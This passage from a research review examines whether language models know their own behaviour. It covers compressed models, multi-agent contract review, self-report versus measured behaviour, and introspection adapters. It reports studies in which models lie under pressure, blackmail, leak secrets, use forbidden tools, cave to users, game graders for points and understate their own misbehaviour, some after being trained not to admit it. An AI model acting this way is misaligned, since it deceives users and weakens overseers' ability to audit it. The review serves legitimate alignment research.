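In another experiment, Izawa and colleagues attached the same LoRA adapter to all three versions of a model and trained it to state the number of bits. The versions received the same text, so the adapter could distinguish them only by their activations. On wordings not used in training, accuracy passed 90% within 600 steps and later reached 100%. As a control, the researchers attached an adapter to three identical 16-bit copies of a model and labelled them 16, 8 and 4 bits. This adapter never did better than chance, so the successful one must have relied on a real difference inside the models.

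But the adapter had learned from GPTQ versions with the weights in groups of 128. With the adapter, all the 8-bit versions compressed with AWQ or round-to-nearest answered "16-bit". Accuracy fell steeply even when only the GPTQ group size changed. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem.

The answers to the other two questions also suggest that the adapter matched patterns to labels. After training, the compressed versions more often described themselves as modified and quantized, but so did the 16-bit originals. If the models had learned a general sense of impairment, the originals should have kept answering "no".

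Some training of this kind does generalise. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to detect when someone had added a concept's pattern to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of patterns for concepts that were not in its training data, with no false alarms. However, the patterns were added in the same way throughout, so an unfamiliar concept may have been an easier test than an unfamiliar compression method would be.

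Izawa and colleagues suggest teaching a model the normal pattern of its uncompressed state and having it report departures from it. Patients already have something like this reference because they remember having two working arms, and they often rely on it too much. A compressed model has no memory of what its activations were like at 16 bits. The researchers also point out that patients have lost a working ability to monitor themselves, while language models probably never developed one.

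### Whether there was a deficit to notice

Anosognosia requires a deficit that the patient is unaware of. Izawa and colleagues' own performance tests cast doubt on whether many of the compressed models have a deficit. The table shows score changes, in points, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Original score | 8-bit GPTQ | 4-bit GPTQ | Worst 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
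| Qwen3 8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −43.3 |

The 8-bit GPTQ versions lost almost no ability, yet the probe still distinguished them from the originals, so it was detecting compression rather than a loss of ability. A model's failure to report this compression is no more anosognosia than a person's failure to mention a tiny brain lesion that shows up only on a scan. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, likewise found that 4-bit and 8-bit compression usually reduced accuracy by between 1% and 4%, with a few much larger losses.

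Two of the compressed versions are closer to a patient with a paralysed arm. Qwen3 32B lost 43 points after 4-bit round-to-nearest, and Gemma lost 19 points after AWQ, even at 8 bits. But the models were asked about modifications and weights, which are the cause of the deficit. This is like asking a patient which artery is blocked, when doctors ask whether the patient can lift the arm. A closer test would be to ask a model, before and after compression, what share of the exam questions it expects to get right.

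Confidence provides an indirect version of this test. Khan and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to its chosen answer. When they compressed Qwen3 0.6B to 4 bits, its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1%, but its average confidence hardly moved, from 0.676 to 0.683. The change score is about zero:

(0.683 − 0.676) ÷ (0.351 − 0.494) ≈ −0.05

Its confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.69 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

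Confidence tracked performance better in other compressed models. When Singh and Sajjad tested a 4-bit Llama 2 7B on recognising toxic comments, its accuracy fell by 14% and its confidence by 13%. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 8B at about 5 bits and at 16 bits on the same 3,000 trivia questions. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 across four subjects in the compressed model, and from 0.64 to 0.68 in the original. The order of the subjects was also the same in both, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. These results show that some self-monitoring can survive mild compression, but because confidence is an implicit measure, they do not show that the model could report a deficit.

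Khan and colleagues also exposed the damage in Qwen3 0.6B by putting each question to the model four times, rearranging the answer options, and averaging the probabilities. The 4-bit model tended to choose the same position whatever option was there, so its answers contradicted one another and its average confidence dropped to 0.39, compared with 0.58 for the original. As with the three texts, the damage showed only when several answers were compared, and here an outside program compared them.

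### Agents that approved a faulty contract

The compressed models did not report their impairment. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) describes a different failure, in which models seemed to notice a defect but approved the work anyway. Fukui compares this to anosodiaphoria, admitting a deficit without concern, rather than to anosognosia.

Fukui planted four contradictions between distant sections in each of four long documents. In a licence agreement, for example, one section sent all disputes to arbitration, while another gave a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Ten model configurations reviewed the documents, either alone or as a team of five agents that divided up the sections and produced a joint report. The table shows six of the ten configurations.

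| Model | Contradictions missed alone | Missed by a team | Team's false alarms on clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with extended reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The teams' misses are unsurprising, because an agent that reviews one half of a contradiction has little reason to look for the other. The agents had also received section labels that did not match the documents. When Fukui corrected the labels and repeated the test with Opus 4.7 on two documents, detection still fell from 87.5% when the model worked alone to 15.0% when it worked in a team. These figures show how much dividing the work reduced detection, but they are not direct evidence of whether the models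 were concerned.

The case for anosodiaphoria comes from the transcripts, which include private notes the agents wrote at two points in each run. In one run with Opus 4.7, the joint report mentioned none of the four contradictions in the licence agreement, although an agent had privately described the contract as "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath". The agents praised their work and worried whether they had been fair to an absent teammate called Emma. Fukui concludes that the model recorded the defect accurately but gave it no weight.

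However, the private note describes a one-sided contract, whereas the planted defects were contradictions. A contract can favour one party in every clause without contradicting itself. The agent may have noticed the bias and missed the contradictions, in which case it did not record a defect that it could then be unconcerned about. Anosodiaphoria is also a patient's lack of concern about their own loss, and this fault was in a document.

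It is also unclear how often this happens. Fukui tried to count confident approvals of faulty documents, but an automated judge was right about roughly half of the cases it flagged at best, and a keyword search could not distinguish false reassurance from ordinary agreement. In the team results, later configurations among the five from Anthropic generally missed fewer contradictions and raised more false alarms, which Fukui interprets as a lower threshold for reporting. This does not suggest growing unconcern. The Opus 4.7 configuration in the transcript reported problems most readily of the five.

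### Other reasons for staying silent

Fukui rejects sycophancy as an explanation because the agents had no one to please, but they did have teammates. An earlier study from the same research programme, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), gave five agents names and personalities, with Emma as a cooperative leader. It asked them to record in private notes everything they had "thought, felt, or noticed". If the later study used similar prompts, some of the concern for Emma may come from the set-up.

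*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites research in which agents abandoned correct answers under pressure from their peers. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the activations of such agents. They asked, for instance, for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, and had three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the activations of agents that gave in still clearly represented the unstated middle step (here, Spain). When the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer, this was true of all four models. An agent can therefore retain a correct premise while stating the group's conclusion, which is the pattern Fukui describes. However, these peers openly asserted something false, while nothing Fukui quotes shows a teammate insisting that the clauses were consistent.

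The task can also discourage corrections. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first shown alone and then placed inside routine requests that discouraged unsolicited comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they were shown alone and 10.0% when they were inside requests. Of the claims each model had corrected when shown alone, it left between 19% and 90% uncorrected inside requests. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy because the pressure comes from the task, not from a user's beliefs.

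They also argue that the models still detected the errors, since one model found the false wording about equally surprising in both settings. But unusual words would be surprising in both settings even if the model had missed the errors, so the argument needs a comparison with true claims. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) has more direct evidence. GPT-4o's written reasoning identified a hidden flaw in the task 40.9% of the time, but its final answers did so only 17.7% of the time.

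Task framing only partly fits Fukui's transcripts. The agents' job was to review the document, so the task required them to report any contradiction. But over a long discussion, finishing the joint report may have become their more immediate goal.

A simpler possibility is that the information was lost between agents. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote committee reports from witnesses' evidence in which each key claim came with two stated limitations. The reports omitted both limitations for 20% to 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model. Fukui's private notes were separate from the agents' contributions to the report, so an observation that an agent never shared could not reach it. If one agent noticed a fault and the others never heard of it, the team would differ from a single patient who knows about a paralysis and does not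 mind.

An examiner could separate these explanations by questioning the agent that wrote the private note, with no teammates present and no report to finish. The examiner would ask whether the two clauses conflict, what would follow from that and whether the client should sign. If the agent explained the conflict and its consequences but still recommended signing, unconcern would be a reasonable description. If it advised against signing, the more likely explanation would be pressure from the group or the task, or a failure to pass the information on. If it could not identify the conflict, it had probably never noticed it.

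## Comparing what released models say about themselves with what they do

Most people who ask a chatbot about its habits are using a released model without an extra adapter or an injected pattern. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether such a model's self-description is specific to it or would fit any AI assistant.

### Predicted and measured rates

The study covered twelve model entries from six companies. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning. Nine evaluations measured how often a model did the following:

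- favoured people of a certain age, gender or race in decisions about loans, parole and so on
- used a forbidden tool under growing pressure
- answered exam questions correctly
- gave up a correct answer when a user objected
- chose an answer it believed to be wrong because it earned more points
- broke an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- passed such a customer to a human
- lied under pressure
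- resorted to blackmail, leaked secrets or let someone die when its goals were under threat

For each situation in an evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model misbehaved and obtained its prediction of that rate. They then correlated the predictions with the measured rates across situations. A high correlation means that the predictions tend to be higher where the model misbehaves more, even if they are all too low. They also calculated the average error, which shows whether the predictions are too low.

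Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates vary by chance. A model that gives in 30% of the time could easily give in on anywhere from 10% to 50% of 20 questions. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could be expected to reach. They left out combinations with a ceiling below about 0.71.

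A model also can't show self-knowledge if it behaves just like every other model. To estimate how much of its behaviour is its own, the researchers compared its rates with the average rates of the other models:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average ÷ noise ceiling)²

If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share ranged from about 0.04 for exam accuracy to about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. It was low for exam accuracy because all the models found the same subjects hard. A model's failure to predict its own behaviour is therefore more informative in the rule-breaking evaluation, although that evaluation had only seven test situations, which makes its correlations imprecise.

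### One model and its objecting users

In the sycophancy evaluation, each situation is an exam subject. The model answers up to 20 multiple-choice questions correctly, and after each one the user insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is the share of correct answers the model abandons.

In their main example, Blandfort and Pawar described the situation to Llama 3.3 70B and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. It answered 0 for every subject. In the subject they show in detail, it also answered 0 when asked about a capable AI assistant. A constant answer gives no information about which subjects are riskier, so it counts as a correlation of zero.

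They then gave Llama the exact questions, including the user's objection, and asked it to predict its response to each one. Llama's average prediction for each subject correlated with its measured rate at 0.20. The other models' average measured rates predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.37.

### Answers that would fit any assistant

The same pattern held across all nine evaluations. The table gives the average correlation with the tested model's behaviour.

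| Source of the prediction | From a description of the situation | From the exact test material |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself (average) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test material helped a lot, but asking the model about itself did not. The other models' 0.35 exaggerates the contrast, because averaging many answers cancels out individual errors. When Blandfort and Pawar compared one model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time, the answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the same model's behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. A model with real self-knowledge should have predicted itself much better than it predicted other models.

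The question about AI agents in general still described the situation to the model as "you", so the model might have imagined its own response and reported that. To check this, the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person. With the test material, the correlations were 0.37 for questions about the model itself and 0.38 for questions about a typical assistant. With only a description, they were 0.07 and 0.06.

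These models applied their general knowledge to themselves, and seem to have had little other basis for their self-descriptions. The stroke patient CF, by contrast, understood what paralysis does to other people but did not apply that knowledge to himself.

A small part of the answers may still have been specific to the model. After the researchers removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, predictions from the test material still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation came mostly from the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. It could reflect self-knowledge, but a model that reads the questions more carefully than the others would get the same result.

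Giving models records of their own measured behaviour in other situations raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. In another check, models predicted behaviour about equally well from their own record (0.24) and from another model's (0.25). A record of past behaviour is useful to any competent reader.

The frontier models, the most capable in the study, did not do detectably better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so they may still be moderately better. Across all twelve entries, models with better exam scores tended to give more accurate self-reports (r = 0.48), though with so few entries this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). With the test material, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32, and the frontier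 models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Several earlier studies gave language models human personality tests and found that the scores did not predict behaviour, but this may only be because traits like extraversion describe chatbots poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each answered every item 30 times.

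A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the items into five traits. Models' scores were very stable from one run to the next. For the outside measurement, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three language models rated nearly all of the answers on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of judges' ratings with human ratings |
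|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope and withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious and quick to refuse) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. The raters often disagreed about individual answers, but their averages were reliable enough to allow a correlation between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. The failure is clearest for guardedness, because people and judges agreed most about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded.

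Verbosity seems to be an exception, but with 25 models its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, a measure that involves no human judgement.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model knows in which situations it gives in most, while Contreras tested whether a model knows that it is more cautious than other models. A purely generic self-description could not show this second kind of knowledge, because every model would give the same one. The models in Contreras's study consistently described themselves differently from one another, but those differences had little to do with their behaviour.

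Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire format. Some items asked models to rate a statement, while others asked them to choose what they would do in a scenario. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (r = −0.07), even for the same tendency. At least one format must therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, but the questions could be at fault as well as the models' self-knowledge.

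Self-reported responsiveness correlated more strongly with the judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). Contreras treats the difference as suggestive because it rests on a single test with p = 0.04. If it is real, language models share some idea of a good assistant that shapes both how they describe themselves and how they judge others, so their self-reports and ratings could agree even when both are wrong.

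### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A third study, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), introduced a benchmark for narrower facts. Its nine tasks include predicting whether a change to a prompt will change the model's answer, how often the model will answer a question correctly, and which part of a prompt affects it most.

In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model has to give their combined weight. The answer is 623. The researchers then added a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one pound less than the correct figure. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. When asked beforehand whether the note would change their answer, all three had said no. GPT-5.5 explained that it would still use the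 stated relationship between the weights.

A raw score on such questions can mislead. If only 5% of changes affect a model's answer, it can be right 95% of the time by always saying no. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that knows the model's overall rates but ignores the individual example:

skill = model's score − simple rule's score

A skill of 0 means that the model does no better than the rule. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek V3.1, reached 0.147.

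Even that may be too generous, because the rule is a meaningful baseline in only seven of the nine tasks. In the other two, the model has to predict its full answer or write an edit that changes its answer. The rule scores zero on both, so any success counts as skill. A model can succeed at the editing task without knowing anything about itself, by writing an edit that would change any model's answer. The published results for three open models show how much these two tasks affect the average. The first two columns give the average skill across all nine tasks, and the last two are calculated from the published scores for the other seven. The training rewarded the models for predicting their own behaviour.

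| Model | Nine tasks, before training | Nine tasks, after training | Seven tasks, before training | Seven tasks, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

On the seven tasks, training raised all three models only to the level of a rule that ignores the example. Some of the improvement came from following the required answer format. Zeng and colleagues attribute 88% of Qwen's gain in raw score to better predictions, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

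Binder and colleagues had found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Zeng and colleagues found this only for some pairs of models. After training on one task, Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, but Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama could.

### Ignorance, habit or concealment

A model may give a wrong self-report because it doesn't know how it behaves, because it hides what it knows, or because training taught it to deny bad behaviour whether or not the denial is true. Given only a description of the situation, models in Blandfort and Pawar's study estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average. The table shows how far each answer was from the measured rate, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

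| Behaviour | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | −0.33 | −0.17 |

The difference reversed for exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, and the models' answers were 0.07 higher for themselves. The models were therefore biased towards favourable answers, not simply towards low numbers about themselves.

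Models' predictions about themselves can be more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general, even when they are more favourable. When models predicted how often they would choose a wrong answer for points, their figures for themselves were almost right on average, while their figures for AI agents were far too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents removed most of the understatement, but developers who switch to that question would not get more accurate estimates. The typical error was 0.27, compared with 0.25 when models were asked about themselves.

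Some of the denials look like habit. On the forbidden-tool test, the models answered 0 for themselves in every situation. The smaller models also answered almost exactly 0 when asked about any other model by name, including rival companies' models. Self-protection would not obviously explain those answers about rivals.

Describing the behaviour more clearly made some denials stronger. A small Gemini model at first estimated it would choose the higher-scoring option 75% of the time. When the researchers spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its estimate fell to 0%, which was less informative.

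A model may also take "how often would you?" as a question about its principles. Blandfort and Pawar found that models often answered questions about themselves with a statement like "I would not" and an estimate of exactly 0, but gave a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. When only the subject of the question changed, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents. Similarly, a person asked how often they would lie to a friend might answer "never" as a promise rather than a forecast.

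If models were hiding accurate self-knowledge, less direct questions should bring some of it out. In the list experiment, where models report only a total, their answers had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Asking in which of two situations a model was more likely to use a forbidden tool did better than asking for a rate (0.21, compared with 0). But asking about AI agents in general did at least as well (0.26), so the model's answers may have reflected only general knowledge.

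The researchers also looked at situations where a model gave different answers for itself and for a typical assistant. If the difference came from self-knowledge, it should have matched how the model behaved differently from other models, but it did not in any of four versions of the test.

One result is weak evidence that a model's habit of denial can sometimes hide real information about its behaviour. Llama 4 Maverick denied using forbidden tools until the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time. It then admitted to some use in 9 of 23 situations, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at 0.47. The evidence is weak because the researchers tried many wordings and this was one success. The same wording did not work on the other models.

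Concealment also doesn't easily explain why self-reported verbosity hardly predicted length, since a model has little reason to misstate how many words it writes. The results suggest that a trained habit makes models underestimate their bad behaviour, and that they don't know where it is most common. The case against concealment is weaker for frontier models, because Blandfort and Pawar ran the list experiment only on the six smaller models. A more capable model could be better at concealing something consistently. It might also recognise a test and behave well, in which case both the self-report and the measured rate would be wrong.

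### Teaching a model its own record

If models don't know how they behave, developers could try teaching them. Blandfort and Pawar used a large set of yes-or-no questions about traits and opinions, in 151 categories, to measure how strongly each model tended to say yes. If a model claims to like risk 70% of the time when that means answering yes, but 40% of the time when that means answering no, its gap is 30 points. They chose this gap because it varies widely between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

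They then trained LoRA adapters on each model's own record. Each training example listed several questions and asked how many out of 100 similar questions the model would answer yes to. The correct response was the rate they had measured, such as 83. After training, they measured the behaviour again and tested the predictions on 40 categories they had left out of training.

| Model | Correlation with own behaviour, before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
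|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their tendency to say yes, by as much as 27 points on average in Llama.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama partly describes its earlier self, but their published table shows this only for Qwen, whose predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions score 0.74 on its old behaviour and 0.93 on its new behaviour. These figures may have been swapped, because the researchers also say that noisy measurements probably lowered Llama's score on its new behaviour, which would make more sense if that score were 0.74. Until someone checks this, Qwen is the better example.

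These correlations also can't detect a uniform change. If training raised every rate by 20 points, the old predictions would still put the categories in the right order, and the correlation would not change. Measuring the size of the prediction errors would reveal the shift.

Training also sometimes made a model behave more like other models. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-report and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between the other models' average and Gemma's behaviour also rose, by 0.12, so part of the improvement came from Gemma's behaviour moving closer to the average. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29. For the other three models, the remaining gain was between 0.07 and 0.14. None of the models improved consistently across the other evaluations.

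The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, in which a model learns to predict a property of its next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reported and measured rates of behaviour hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Evidently, a model can learn to predict properties of its next response without learning how it tends to behave.

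### When another round of training would help

Training a model to report its own behaviour can change that behaviour and make the report wrong. Suppose a hypothetical model D gives in to users 60% of the time, and its developers train it to report that figure. As a side effect, the training reduces the rate to 40%. The model reports 60%, as trained, which is now 20 points too high.

The developers could return to the original weights and train the model to report 40% instead. This training will have a side effect too, and it may depend on the number that the model learns. Suppose the new rate follows this rule:

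rate after training = 40 + 0.25 × (reported rate − 60)

| Round | Rate that model D learns to report | Rate at which it then gives in | Error in the report (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| 2 | 40% | 35% | +5 |
| 3 | 35% | 33.75% | +1.25 |

Each round cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size, and the process settles at about 33.3%, where the model's behaviour matches its self-report. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed point.

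The process converges because changing the reported rate changes the behaviour by a smaller amount. If the multiplier were −1.5 instead of 0.25, the errors would be +20, −30 and +45, and each round would make the report less accurate. Starting each round from the latest version instead of the original weights could also keep the report wrong. If every round lowered the real rate by 10 points, whatever the model learned to report, the report would stay 10 points too high until the real rate reached zero.

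Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so they can't show which case applies to real models. Gemma came close to a fixed point immediately because its behaviour hardly changed. This suggests methods that disturb behaviour less may be more useful than extra rounds.

Zeng and colleagues tried something similar to repeated rounds. While training Llama 3.1 8B to predict how often an edit would change its answer, they periodically measured its current behaviour and updated some of the training labels. The model's score was the probability that it gave a higher estimate to an edit that changed its answer than to one that didn't. When they trained it with rewards, it scored 0.70 without the updates and between 0.51 and 0.67 with them. When they trained it on written examples that included its own earlier answers, the updates made little difference.

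The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to the small changes in behaviour, which left little to update. The test may also have favoured the untrained model's labels. The held-out examples seem to come from the same data as the training examples, which the researchers had labelled using that model. If those labels stayed the same, a model that accurately reported its new behaviour would have lost points. A fair test would also measure the final model's behaviour on the held-out examples.

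### What one measurement can miss

Contreras measured each model's self-report and behaviour in a single period, as did Blandfort and Pawar outside their training experiment. Such surveys test how well a model's self-report matches its behaviour in general, but not whether it stays accurate when the behaviour changes.

A model's self-report can be accurate without having tracked a change in behaviour. The invented model C's self-report became accurate only because its behaviour moved to match it. A generic self-description can become accurate in the same way when training makes a model more typical, as it partly did with Gemma. Conversely, the invented model B would score poorly in a survey even though its self-report followed the change.

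A generic self-description also differs from the petrified self of Alzheimer's disease because it may never have been accurate. To find out whether a model's self-description is outdated or generic, researchers could compare it with the behaviour of the model's previous version and of unrelated models. An outdated self-description should fit the previous version best, whereas a generic one should fit all of them about equally well.

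Blandfort and Pawar already have the data for a simpler before-and-after test. They ran three frontier models with and without written reasoning, which changed the models' behaviour but not their weights. The accuracy of the self-reports changed little on average, but that doesn't show whether the answers changed with the behaviour. The test would compare the change in each answer with the change in the corresponding behaviour rate.

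## Training models to report how fine-tuning changed them

Blandfort and Pawar taught each model its own measured record, so they had to measure every model first. An adapter that had learned how to describe such changes in general could be attached to a model whose behaviour nobody has measured. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train such an adapter in *Introspection Adapters*. They made hundreds of copies of a model, gave each copy a known behaviour, and trained a single LoRA adapter to make every copy describe its own behaviour.

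### One adapter for many copies

Most of the experiments started from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers built 682 behaviours in eight categories into copies of the model. One copy played down fire risks, another brought up tidal pools whatever the subject, and a third introduced errors only when a user asked it to fix spelling. For most categories, the researchers instructed the original model to show a behaviour, kept the answers that showed it, and trained a copy on them. In some categories they also rewrote or removed answers that mentioned the behaviour, so that the copies would not learn a description of it from the training data.

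They then trained the shared adapter to minimise this quantity:

loss(A) = −average of log p(y | x), computed with the weights M + Δᵢ + A

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the set of added weights that gave copy i its behaviour, and A is the introspection adapter. x is a general question about whether the model has any unusual habits, and y is the correct description, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm". The loss falls as the correct description becomes more probable, and training adjusts only A. The questions can indicate the type of behaviour but not the particular one, so the adapter must use the effects of Δᵢ to produce a description that mentions fire for one copy and tidal pools for another.

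Adapters trained this way often gave plausible but false reports, so the researchers added a second stage. The adapter wrote reports for copies it had not trained on, and another language model scored them from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the adapter to assign higher probability to reports that scored 7 or more than to reports that scored at least two points lower.

### How well it worked on new models

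The adapter did well on new copies with behaviours of a familiar type. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, and the larger models did not describe themselves noticeably better.

The grading was lenient. The judge was instructed to accept "I have issues with response length" as a correct description of a model that writes very long answers, although it would also fit a model that writes very short ones. Someone who wants to know how a model has changed usually needs to know the direction of the change.

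AuditBench, a harder test, consists of 56 models with 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly promoting a country's interests. Anthropic reports that before further training taught the models not to admit anything, those that had learned a behaviour from example conversations admitted it on about 9% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from invented documents did so on about 51%.

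In the AuditBench test, an AI agent questioned each finished model using one or more auditing tools, then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. The 59% also depends on the agent and its ten guesses, so it doesn't mean that 59% of the adapter's statements were true.

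More varied training helped less on AuditBench than on familiar types of behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3 14B on seven categories of behaviour instead of one, correct descriptions of new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, they rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

The adapter also tended to report what a model did without explaining why. One model had learned 52 habits that exploit the preferences of an automatic grader. It reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never stated that it was trying to please the grader. In another test, nine models answered harmful requests if they were written in code. The adapter's reports, condensed into five guesses, revealed the harmful compliance in 57.8% of trials but did not mention the code. On psychiatric scales like the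 SUMD, this would count as awareness of symptoms without correct attribution.

### Changes that nobody chose

In all these tests, someone had chosen the behaviour before the model learned it. But developers usually worry about side effects, such as a customer-service model becoming easier to talk into writing a phishing email. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tuning adapters that other people had published, 121 for Qwen3 14B and 92 for Gemma 3 12B.

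The adapters taught models to do things like answer medical questions, write code and talk like a pirate. Some of the safety changes were presumably deliberate, though, since the published list includes adapters from safety research, such as one named for direct refusals and one trained on insecure code.

The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement. A language model scored every answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully). For each category, they calculated:

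shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score of the original model

If the average for fraud rose from 1.4 to 1.7, the shift would be +0.3. A shift of less than 0.08 in either direction counted as "largely unchanged", one from 0.08 up to 0.6 as "slightly" riskier or safer, and anything larger as "substantially" riskier or safer.

Fine-tuned models became riskier on average in many categories, but both model families became safer on copyright. In many categories the differences between models were larger than the average shift, so a developer could not predict one model's shift from the average.

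The labels are less reliable in small categories. Political persuasion has only 20 requests, so moving a single answer from 1 to 3 raises the average by 0.1 and changes the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier". In the violence category, which has 327 requests, the same change raises the average by only 0.006. Three of the four categories that the researchers kept out of training have 35 requests or fewer, so the labels are noisiest on the hardest tests.

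### What the untrained models' scores mean

Yoshida and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models directly how their safety had changed. Among the models set aside for testing, the Qwen models gave the right direction (safer, unchanged or riskier) in 12.9% of cases and the Gemma models in 29.4%, both below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

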